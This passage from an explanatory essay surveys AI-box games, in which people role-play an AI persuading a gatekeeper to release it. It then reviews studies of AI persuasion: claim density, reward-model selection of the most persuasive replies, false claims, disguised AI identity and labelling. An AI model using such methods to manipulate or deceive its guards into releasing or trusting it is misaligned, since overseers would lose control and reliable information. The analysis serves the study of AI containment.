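| After July 2002 | Yudkowsky, three gatekeepers | Thousands of dollars | One released, two held | Results, and a comment by the one who released |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage, MixedNuts | – | Held | Accounts by both |
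| 2013 | Fjoelsvider, Tuxedage | – | Held, AI player gave up | Gatekeeper's account |
| 2013 | Tuxedage, SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 for a win | Released | Accounts by both; a third person read the log |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage, Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for a win | Held | Accounts by both |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage, anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for a win | Held | Accounts by both; a third person read the log |
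| By December 2013 | Tuxedage, anonymous | – | Released | Result |
| By September 2015 | pinkgothic | – | Released | Account and log |
| About 2024 | Ra, Datawitch | None | Released | Gatekeeper's account |
| – | Player in *I played as AI in AI Box*, anonymous | – | Held | AI player's account |
| – | Player in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* | – | Held | AI player's account |

### How often gatekeepers give way

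The table contains seven releases in fifteen games, but this doesn't mean that gatekeepers lose about half the time. Even Yudkowsky's record, which is complete as far as he has said, is consistent with almost any loss rate.

He won three games out of five. Suppose that each gatekeeper had the same chance *p* of releasing him and that the games were independent. An exact 95 percent interval runs from the value of *p* at which three or more wins would be very unlikely to the value at which three or fewer would be very unlikely, with "very unlikely" meaning a probability of 2.5 percent:

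10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.147

1 − 5p⁴(1 − p) − p⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.947

The interval is therefore about 15 to 95 percent. For Tuxedage's two wins in five as the AI, the same method gives about 5 to 85 percent. Either player might usually fail or usually succeed.

Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes games but only one of his three high-stakes ones. This could mean that gatekeepers hold out better when they have more money at stake, but it could also easily be chance. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, they would have included both low-stakes games 30 percent of the time. Adding the three games for which Tuxedage reported stakes makes the pattern clearer. The two players won all three games played for $40 or less and one of the five played for hundreds or thousands of dollars. If those four wins had fallen at random among the eight games,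 they would have included all three low-stakes games about 7 percent of the time. But nobody planned this comparison before the games were played, and the games differed in other ways, such as Alexei's change to the rules.

If the effect of money is real, it is mildly reassuring about actual guards, who would have much more than $5,000 to lose. It would also mean that a gatekeeper's promise is weaker than it sounds in games where she loses nothing by breaking it.

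The gatekeepers were not typical people either. Yudkowsky's early policy was to play only against people who wanted to use a box to contain superhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Such people should be harder to persuade than average, unless their confidence stops them from preparing. Many later gatekeepers were readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and one of them wondered whether people there let the AI out because they take arguments too seriously. The AI player in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection* had no shortage of volunteers for the gatekeeper's role, and some volunteers may be more interested in seeing what happens than in winning.

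Which games people write about probably matters even more, because a game in which the gatekeeper just says no for two hours makes a dull story. In the comments on Datawitch's account, two people mention having won as gatekeepers, and one of them asks whether games that end as expected go unreported. To illustrate the possible distortion with invented numbers, suppose that gatekeepers release the AI in 50 games out of 1,000. If players report 40 of those 50 games but only 95 of the other 950, then about 30 percent of the published games end in release, although the true figure is 5 percent.

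There is some evidence that releases are rare. Tuxedage wrote, under the same report in which the task is called ridiculously easy, that a win for the AI was "definitely the exception rather than the norm" among the many games people had played. Another commenter there vaguely remembered a series of games in which one player, as the AI, persuaded everyone to release it except a devout Christian woman who thought the field of AI immoral. But the commenter called their memory extremely fallible, so this is weak evidence.

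These impressions can all be right if AI players differ greatly in skill. The average win rate across all players would then be of little use for judging a highly capable AI. The best players' records would be more informative, but the two players with known records have each played only five games as the AI.

The gatekeepers' own estimates of Tuxedage's chances don't help much, because someone who has just spent hours in an intense argument is poorly placed to judge how strangers would have done. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 10 percent chance of winning before their game, and afterwards gave him a 90 percent chance against the average person. Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, who had both just beaten Tuxedage, said 80 and 90 percent.

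### Whether one release is enough

Yudkowsky was arguing against the claim that a firm resolution always holds against mere words. One genuine case of a firmly resolved gatekeeper releasing the AI because of what the other player typed would refute that claim, however rare such cases are. It would also be a strong case, because the gatekeeper knows the other player's aim and exact request.

Sceptics can doubt that the gatekeepers who lost were firmly resolved to win. A commenter on *The hardcore AI box experiment* thought the game "trivially easy" for any gatekeeper who wanted to win. One player's loss to Yudkowsky partly confirms this, because that player was trying to be indifferent to the money. But if losing counts as proof that a gatekeeper didn't want to win, no game could count against the sceptics. Testing their claim requires measuring gatekeepers' resolve before the game starts.

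Hal Finney, one of Yudkowsky's readers, suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and give her reasons to keep the AI in. Anyone could then read the exchange and judge how committed she was, and her defeat would be much more impressive. A large bet would serve the same purpose. One commenter on Datawitch's account offered to stake $10,000 against $1,000 on holding out as gatekeeper, and predicted that nobody would accept. A second commenter offered similar odds. An AI player with more than a 1 in 11 chance of success should take such a bet.

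Because of the secrecy rule, outsiders also can't tell why a gatekeeper released the AI. Several sceptics suspect she wanted other people to take the dangers of AI more seriously. She may also have wanted to do a friend a favour, or accepted a secret bribe. One commenter pointed out that the published wins might all be cases where the AI player persuaded the gatekeeper to pretend.

The same commenter suggested a compromise in which a trusted third party would read the log and report only whether it showed a bribe or a wish to publicize AI safety. Tuxedage had already done something similar. MixedNuts read the log of the game against SoundLogic and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for one of the anonymous games. Someone reading a log can rule out a bribe offered in the chat, but not a motive that the gatekeeper never mentioned. MixedNuts and Alexei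 also belonged to the same small community as the players.

Tuxedage gave the winnings to MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, to remove any suspicion of collusion. But a gatekeeper who sympathised with MIRI would mind losing the money much less, and so would have less reason to hold out. One of Datawitch's readers suggested a better recipient, a charity that the gatekeeper would rather not support.

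A gatekeeper may also give in just to end the conversation. Another reader imagined a stranger being as cruel as possible for two hours and thought losing might be less unpleasant than staying. The conversation would then really have broken the gatekeeper's resolution, but mainly because losing a game matters so little.

SoundLogic's case is the hardest for a sceptic to explain away. He was experienced, he had won before, he paid for losing, and somebody else read the log. When commenters later asked whether he still stood by his decision, he said that he didn't, after "a fair bit of thought". He said it had lasted too long to be a momentary lapse, and described it as a phase that Tuxedage had induced. This would be an odd thing to admit if he were only trying to advertise the dangers of AI. It sounds more like he changed his mind under pressure and changed it back once the pressure had gone.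 A real guard in the same state would have opened the box before the phase ended.

Some gatekeepers therefore probably meant to keep the AI in the box but let it out because of what they read. Otherwise, several people who had boasted that they couldn't lose must have lied about losing or badly misunderstood why they lost. But most people who would trust a guard believe only that a careful one with a lot at stake would nearly always refuse, and a handful of games can't refute that.

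### How a game differs from a real box

Several features of the game make a release more likely than it would be with a real AI. The most important is that the gatekeeper knows a release would harm nobody, because no dangerous system exists. Her reasons to refuse are pride and perhaps $20, whereas a real guard would fear a catastrophe.

The gatekeeper also can't leave or get help. A reader of *I played as AI in AI Box* said that he would answer a real AI by thinking its argument over until the next day and discussing it with some smart people. The game does not allow this. A gatekeeper who asks for time is only told that it has passed, and she continues the same conversation just as tired as before. If much of the AI player's success depends on speed and exhaustion, as Tuxedage's account suggests, a night's sleep could undo a good deal of it.

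The AI player also has an advantage over a real AI because he controls the facts of the scenario. He can produce a cure for cancer by typing a sentence, or announce that the world's best scientists have checked his reasoning and found no mistake. A real AI would have to invent the cure or deceive the scientists, though a very capable system might manage either.

Other differences make a release less likely in the game. The AI player is a human with only a few hours, while a real guard might talk to a system every working day for years. He can't win by trickery, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept something that would let a real AI escape. Whatever he offers is imaginary, so the gatekeeper loses nothing by turning down a cure for cancer, whereas a guard who turned down a real one would have to live with the deaths. Refusing everything, which is easy in the game, might be very hard in a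 laboratory. Datawitch makes a similar point, and thinks that if AI players can win at all with such handicaps, this is at least weak evidence that a superintelligent AI could too.

Knowing that a human is typing could make the gatekeeper easier or harder to persuade. She may not want to disappoint a person who has worked hard to prepare, and in some games he is a friend. But she can also dismiss the AI's claim to be suffering, because she knows the player is human. Whichever effect is larger, the games can't show whether knowing that a speaker is an AI protects anyone, since no gatekeeper believes she is facing one. They test whether she can keep a resolution when she knows in advance that the other player will try to persuade her and what he will ask for.

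There is no reason to think the differences cancel out. A gatekeeper who gives in during an experiment might have held firm if lives were at stake and she had a colleague to ask, and one who holds out for two hours against a bored stranger might give in to a system that had already saved her daughter's life.

Prisons offer a comparison with real stakes. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that prisoners and guards constantly play something like this game, and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Another reader objected that escapes do happen, but the hospital escape they described involved a prisoner getting away from an escort, not persuading a guard. Prison guards have training, colleagues and a job to lose, and they can end a conversation. If they rarely give in, it may be more because of these supports than because of their resolve. Prisoners, like the people playing the AI, are also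 limited to human powers of persuasion.

### Putting a language model in the box

A language model could now play the AI, so that the gatekeeper would really be talking to one. But not every experiment called an AI-box experiment tests the gatekeeper's resolve. In one recreation from October 2025, Claude, Anthropic's language model, played the investigator. In its reasoning, Claude described its role as an investigator who does not know that the AI wants to be released. This investigator was not played by a human, had not been warned, and had not promised to keep the AI contained.

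A useful version would need many human gatekeepers who had each promised to refuse and would lose a meaningful sum by giving in. The researchers could randomly assign them to a language model, a skilled human, or a partner who made no attempt to persuade them. The last group would show how many people release the AI out of boredom or curiosity. Some gatekeepers in each group could be allowed to sleep on the decision or call a friend, to test how much the ban on both has helped the AI players. The researchers would publish every result, including the uninteresting ones.

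Even if none of 100 gatekeepers in an experiment released the AI, the true chance of release for each could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an AI that could approach dozens of guards could have a good chance of persuading at least one.

The researchers would probably also have to forbid some of the methods that matter most. Tuxedage spent nearly as long making sure that SoundLogic was all right as on the game itself, and held back the harshest tactic as a last resort. When SoundLogic heard about that tactic afterwards, he said that it would have worked on him if done right, and that he would have been seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve such tactics, so a controlled experiment would show how well people resist a persuader who doesn't use them.

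## How strongly current AI persuades people who are not told what it is

Most experiments on AI persuasion give the AI an easier task than persuading someone to let it out of a box. The person has an ordinary political opinion and loses nothing by changing it. At this task, current AI systems have beaten every group of humans that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited to compete with them, including champion debaters. How the AI won matters as much as the result, because some methods of persuasion would stop working once people knew they were talking to a machine, and others might not.

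### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Each person was paired by text with a human or an AI and wasn't told which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten policy positions. The researchers instructed the AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade people by giving them information.

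The researchers sought out skilled human persuaders. Besides a baseline group of 132 ordinary online workers, they invited 87 top performers from a three-week persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid each of them for about eight hours of preparation. The 19 professional canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best tournament winner, debater and canvasser each won £1,000.

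| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points on the 0 to 100 scale, roughly half as far again as the debaters.

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, because a few people could have beaten the AI even if the average person didn't. The best of them, a debater who had received extra coaching, moved people by 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. This method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which makes gifted persuaders look less exceptional. But when the researchers checked without that adjustment, they still found no good evidence that any human persuader had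 beaten the AI. They didn't test politicians or experienced salespeople, who might have done better.

The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. But someone can change sides without changing her mind very much, for example by moving from 45 to 55 on the scale.

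In the fourth experiment, 18 of the fundraising firm's canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated more. People also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. The canvassers presumably work mostly in person, and might have done better face to face.

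Claude had instructions to give people concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments, general information about the issue had been the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Persuading people to act may therefore require different facts than just persuading them to agree.

### Why the AI was ahead

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was that the AI wrote much more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over six exchanges, the AI wrote about 1,760 words and a debater about 320.

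Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims that each persuader made in a conversation, a measure called claim density. The AI made about 37 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how much each group changed opinions. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

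That is only a correlation, and persuaders who make many claims may also be better in other ways. So the researchers tried to close the gap, first by improving the humans and then by slowing down the AI.

The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they made 54 percent more claims per conversation, though from a low base. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

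The researchers then limited the AI to replies of about 55 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. Its claims fell from 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7. People talked to the slowed-down AI for as long as they did to the fast one, so the fast AI's lead didn't come from holding their attention for longer. They rated the slowed-down AI lower on every reported measure of warmth and content, with the largest drops in the strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned.

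The slowed-down AI wrote more slowly, wrote less and made fewer claims, so the experiment doesn't show that the number of claims alone made the difference. The researchers also don't know why making many claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

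An AI doesn't need to hide what it is to persuade people in this way, since it can still write 294 words in under a second after disclosing that it is an AI. Hiding might make it less persuasive, because an AI posing as a colleague has to type at a colleague's speed. People rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points higher for seeming human, but it persuaded them less because the effect of saying less outweighed any gain from seeming human.

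However, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants beforehand whether the persuader was an AI, so the results can't show how much telling them would have reduced its effect. People who know that a machine is writing might trust each claim less, in which case 37 claims could persuade them less than 12 claims they trusted.

The slowed-down AI also suggests a defence for the guard. Her employer could limit the system to a few dozen words every minute and a half, even if no one knew what it was trying to do. This might remove its advantage over the best humans, but it would not make the system harmless, since the slowed-down AI still moved opinions about as far as a coached champion debater did. The limit would also make a useful assistant more tedious to use.

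A much more capable AI probably couldn't extend its lead far just by writing more. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. The researchers assumed that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, so going from 37 to 74 would add only 2 or 3 points, and people would have to read replies of nearly 600 words. To do much better, a system would have to choose its claims better or persuade in some other way, and experiments on current models can't show how much either could help.

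### What makes a model more persuasive, and less accurate

Some current models are considerably more persuasive than others, and size is only part of the reason. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions by about 1.6 points more. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points by increasing computing power alone would take nearly a million times as much.

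Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, can make a bigger difference than added computing power. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart that were probably about the same size. The later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, a slightly bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

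To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the largest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small, publicly downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the earlier GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points on average to the leading companies' models.

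This partly answers the objection that AI can't become very good at persuasion because it gets too little feedback. Researchers can collect tens of thousands of pieces of feedback on opinions, and this helps models become more persuasive, though the leading models improved only slightly with this kind of practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that took part in both studies, withholds most of the transcripts from the debater experiments, partly because someone could use them to train persuasive models.

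Models were 27 percent more persuasive when told to give facts and evidence than when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and no other strategy worked as well. Models told to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than models given no strategy. GPT-4o was also 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message.

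Tailoring arguments to the person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. But even in the most detailed versions, the models had only the person's opinion, the reasons for it, and nine facts such as age and political party. Tuxedage had far more information than that when preparing for SoundLogic.

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training used. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average conversation.

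The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study, suggests that models may make false claims because they have to keep producing facts and eventually run out of reliable ones.

In the later debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A guard who knows that she is talking to an AI would have the same difficulty spotting inaccuracies, because knowing this doesn't reveal which of its 37 claims is false.

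### Persuaders who argue for the wrong answer

Policy questions usually have no agreed right answer, so a changed opinion may be an improvement. A quiz lets researchers see when persuasion does harm. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 Americans ten questions with two possible answers each. Some worked alone, and others chatted about each question with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. They paid bonuses to the most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans.

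People who worked alone got 70 percent of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, accuracy rose to 78 percent with a human and 82 percent with Claude. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62 percent with a human and 55 percent with Claude, a drop about twice as large. Claude's advantage was less certain when it argued for the right answer, because the difference was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers left out the easiest questions.

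The researchers repeated the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, and new participants. DeepSeek was better than the earlier human persuaders at arguing for wrong answers, but not at arguing for right ones.

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human. This gap fell by about a point with each further question, which would put it at around 4 points by the tenth. People became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, but kept following it at about the same rate when it argued for right ones. The rate at which they followed human persuaders didn't fall in either case.

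Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, so they seem to have noticed that it was misleading them. After such an experience, people followed Claude's advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent before. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and people who see through one false argument may be harder to fool in general. But then the same difference should have appeared with human persuaders, and it didn't.

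This kind of protection depends on the AI's record, and Claude's was terrible because it had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, often on subjects people already knew something about. The politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right would have no such warning. The quiz shows that people can learn to distrust an AI that keeps lying to them, but a clever system would give them much less evidence that it was lying.

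In the debater experiments, the AI used fewer confident words, such as "absolutely" and "completely", than the humans did, and controlling for them didn't reduce its lead. The information it gave better explains that lead. Information may matter less in a quick chat about a quiz question, where Claude wrote about 70 words in all. Liu and colleagues suspected that part of Claude's advantage came from confident words.

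### What people knew or guessed

The quiz takers had more warning than the people in the debater experiments. Liu and colleagues told them that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its advice "may or may not be helpful". They knew that their partner might mislead them, but not whether it was a person or an AI, or on which questions it might do so.

Claude had instructions to write casually, make occasional typing mistakes, and always pretend to be helping if anyone asked. It insisted in one answer that Darwin's ship was the Endeavour and not the Beagle, adding, "i remember studying this in my history of science class". Very few people believed it was human. At the end of the quiz, 91 percent of those who answered the question correctly said that their partner was an AI.

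People were much worse at recognising humans. About half of those with a human partner thought they had been talking to an AI, which allows a rough test of whether it matters who people think is speaking. Those who believed they had an AI partner followed its advice about as often as those who believed they had a human one. But the groups were small, and people may have formed their belief only when the researchers asked for it at the end of the quiz, in which case they had no chance to be on guard from the start.

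The consent form in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments said that participants might talk to an AI model. In the debater experiments, nobody asked people what they thought they were talking to, but receiving 294 words in less than a second is quite a strong hint that the writer is an AI. Many people in all these experiments therefore probably knew or suspected that they were talking to an AI, and it still persuaded them.

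This makes the experiments better evidence about the guard than they first appear, but worse evidence about the employee who thinks a colleague is writing to her, because the AI in them didn't have a colleague's standing. Covert AI accounts on Reddit come closer to the employee's situation, since readers there assume a person is writing.

### How long the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again after a month and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

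In September 2026, 2,782 participants in the debater experiments answered the policy questions again. Most participants had held their conversations about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and detected no effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

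About a seventh of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas an effect that lost 60 percent of its strength every month would have almost disappeared by then. The fading therefore probably slows down, and a small part of the change may last a long time. But the two studies used different models and participants, so their results don't form a single curve.

Even a small lasting effect is useful evidence that people changed their minds, because participants who were only giving the answer they thought a researcher wanted would be unlikely to still do so ten months later. The lasting effect is also some evidence against the idea that the AI merely overwhelms people with text. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, but the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did.

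All these figures were measured after one conversation on each issue, or very few. Nobody in these experiments talked to the same persuader every day, as many people do with a chatbot. Daily conversations might renew the effect before it faded, or people might tire of the arguments, much as the quiz takers grew wary of Claude. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

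### From a paid survey to a guard

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part for pay. Outside a survey, few people would spend 14 minutes reading an AI's case for a policy change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that leading systems out-argue experts in studies but says this hasn't carried over to the real world, because AIs "can't make you listen".

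That is a serious objection to the idea that chatbots will soon decide elections, but it applies less to the people with the most power over an AI. Guards, auditors and politicians with AI advisers have to read what the system writes as part of their work, so they may listen to it more than anyone else.

The human persuaders in the experiments were at a disadvantage because they were strangers to the people they talked to. A doctor or an old friend might have done much better than a champion debater. The AI was unfamiliar too, but a system that someone consults every day would not stay unfamiliar. The researchers also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but probably slowed the persuaders down. In ordinary life, a campaigner with good prepared text might close some of the gap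 with AI.

The stakes were low throughout. People could change their minds about a policy privately, and the most they could give away was £1. For the first ten of the 707 issues in the 2025 study, the researchers deliberately chose positions with moderate public support, which left room for opinions to shift. A question such as whether to release a dangerous machine is different, because the guard and everyone else would have to live with the consequences of a yes.

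The quiz takers came closest to having a reason to resist, since they could lose a bonus by accepting a wrong answer. When Claude tried to get them to choose a wrong answer, it succeeded nearly half the time, though they would have got about 30 percent wrong without its help. Unlike a guard, who can simply refuse, they could protect themselves only by working out which advice was false, because refusing all of it would have meant losing the good advice too. Nobody in any of these experiments had promised to refuse, so we can't tell from them how much such a promise would have helped.

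## Experiments that tell people they face an AI, or what it wants

The quiz takers, and the people whom debaters and AI systems tried to persuade, had to guess who was writing to them. In other experiments, researchers give everyone the same kind of message and change only what they tell people about the speaker. If people who think a human is speaking are persuaded more than people who know it is an AI, the difference shows how much the AI gains by hiding that it is an AI.

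### Labels on written arguments

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a short argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the team corrected the factual errors by hand. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the text, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

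Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference. The group that saw the AI label and the group that saw no label differed by 0.11 points, and the 95 percent interval ruled out a gap of more than about 2 points either way. People who saw the AI label moved about 1 point less than those who saw the human label, but this could easily be due to chance.

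These results are more informative than they would be in a chat experiment, because many people learned something from the label. Of those who were not told who the author was, 39 percent thought a human had written the argument, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it.

However, the label called the AI an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies that few people have firm views on, and used arguments based on evidence, which should depend less on who makes them than personal appeals do. There were some signs of a small advantage for a human author. Older people moved about 3 points less when they saw the AI label than when they saw the human one. When the researchers excluded everyone who disbelieved the label they were shown, the gap between the two labels grew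 to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance.

### When people think they are talking to a human

Identity might matter more in a conversation, where people respond to a partner as well as to an argument. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o try to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. They told some people their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert", and designed the chat so that the expert could plausibly be human.

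After two rounds of conversation, people's confidence in a belief they had named had fallen by about 10 points if it was a conspiracy theory and by about 5 if it was another kind of belief. Whether the researchers had called the partner an AI or an expert made no significant difference.

The disguise only partly worked. In the expert group, 45 percent of people wrote comments showing they thought their partner was human, and 21 percent suspected it was an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

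Boissin and colleagues also report that the data favour a model without the label by a factor of more than 500,000. That model also leaves out the chatbot's tone and every interaction between tone, label and type of belief, so the figure is evidence against all these effects together. The evidence against an effect of the label alone may be much weaker.

A later experiment with a similar design got a different result. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against a conspiracy theory they held about the disease. They told one group it was talking to an AI and another that it was talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To support the story, they gave the supposed human a background, slow replies and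 occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours.

People's confidence in their theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human. It hardly changed in a control group that chatted with the AI about the fire department. People rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human. Ballot and colleagues had predicted a larger drop when people knew they were talking to an AI, because they expected a machine to seem more neutral and less of a threat to people's pride.

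This is direct evidence that a successful disguise can make an AI much more persuasive, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Among the people told that their partner was human, the researchers excluded 87 who doubted it, leaving about 180. They had no such reason to exclude anyone from the AI group. People who see through a false identity may be harder to persuade. The average for everyone told that their partner was human would have been about 11 points if the 87 had moved by 7, like the people who knew about the AI, and about 9 if they hadn't moved at all. The difference between 9 and 7 could be due to chance.

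Both figures matter to an AI that wants to deceive people. It can expect the 13 points from people who believe it, but about a third of those given the story had doubts, and in an office any of them might report the AI. A more capable AI could presumably keep up a false identity better than Claude did, especially since the researchers had told Claude to admit to being an AI if anyone asked.

Ballot and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differed from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may care more about the source when their health is at stake, and they may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. If wariness is growing, knowing that they are talking to an AI could protect people more in future. But the messages may also have seemed odd to people who knew they came from an AI, because the researchers had a second copy of Claude rewrite them in a more human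 and less polite tone.

Knowing that the speaker is an AI can also give people a reason to dismiss it. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes transcripts from an earlier experiment in which an AI argued openly against conspiracy theories. One person told the AI that it was "an AI model that can't distinguish nuance" and that it took everything it read as true. The guard could say the same to her AI, but the objection would be harder to believe if the AI had been right about most things for a year.

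### Rating a message and being moved by it

Many older studies found that people think less of a text when they learn that an AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, people preferred vaccination messages that seemed to come from human health authorities. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

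People may rate a message lower and still be persuaded by it, so asking how persuasive they find an argument is different from measuring their opinion before and after they read it. One study in the review supports this explanation, because people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its author less competent but didn't rate the advice as worse and were just as willing to use it.

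Some of the drops in ratings were also very small. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, Lim and Schmälzle (2023) asked 142 young adults to judge messages against vaping. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI's messages averaged 4.31 without source labels and 4.23 with them, while the average for human messages rose from 4.18 to 4.21. The labels narrowed the AI's lead but didn't significantly change how people ranked the messages from best to worst.

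But the outcome measured can't explain all the differences between studies. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer. The AI's advantage disappeared when people knew the source. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a warning label on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations and made them slightly less willing to share the posts.

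Huang and Wang's review of 121 experiments doesn't fit the explanation neatly either. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that the review found AI and human communicators equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviour. The AI did worse only at changing what people said they intended to do.

Whether people have to trust the source may matter more. A reader can weigh an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it. But a photograph of a flood is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there, and few people can check legal advice themselves. Readers also have to trust news headlines, and *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt headlines with an AI label even when the headlines are true or written by a human.

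If this is right, telling the guard she is talking to an AI would protect her best against claims she can't check, such as a report that a dam is about to fail. It would do little against an argument she finds convincing on its merits. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of message directly, so this is only a guess, though it fits most of the results.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

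Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment on AI labels and intent notices in the last week of July 2026. Their 1,500 participants chatted with a GPT-5.6 model about one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, the method that had worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study.

The control group saw no notice. Before the chat, a second group saw a card saying that their partner was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The intent group's card also stated the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including one to hide its goal.

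| Notice | Number of people | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
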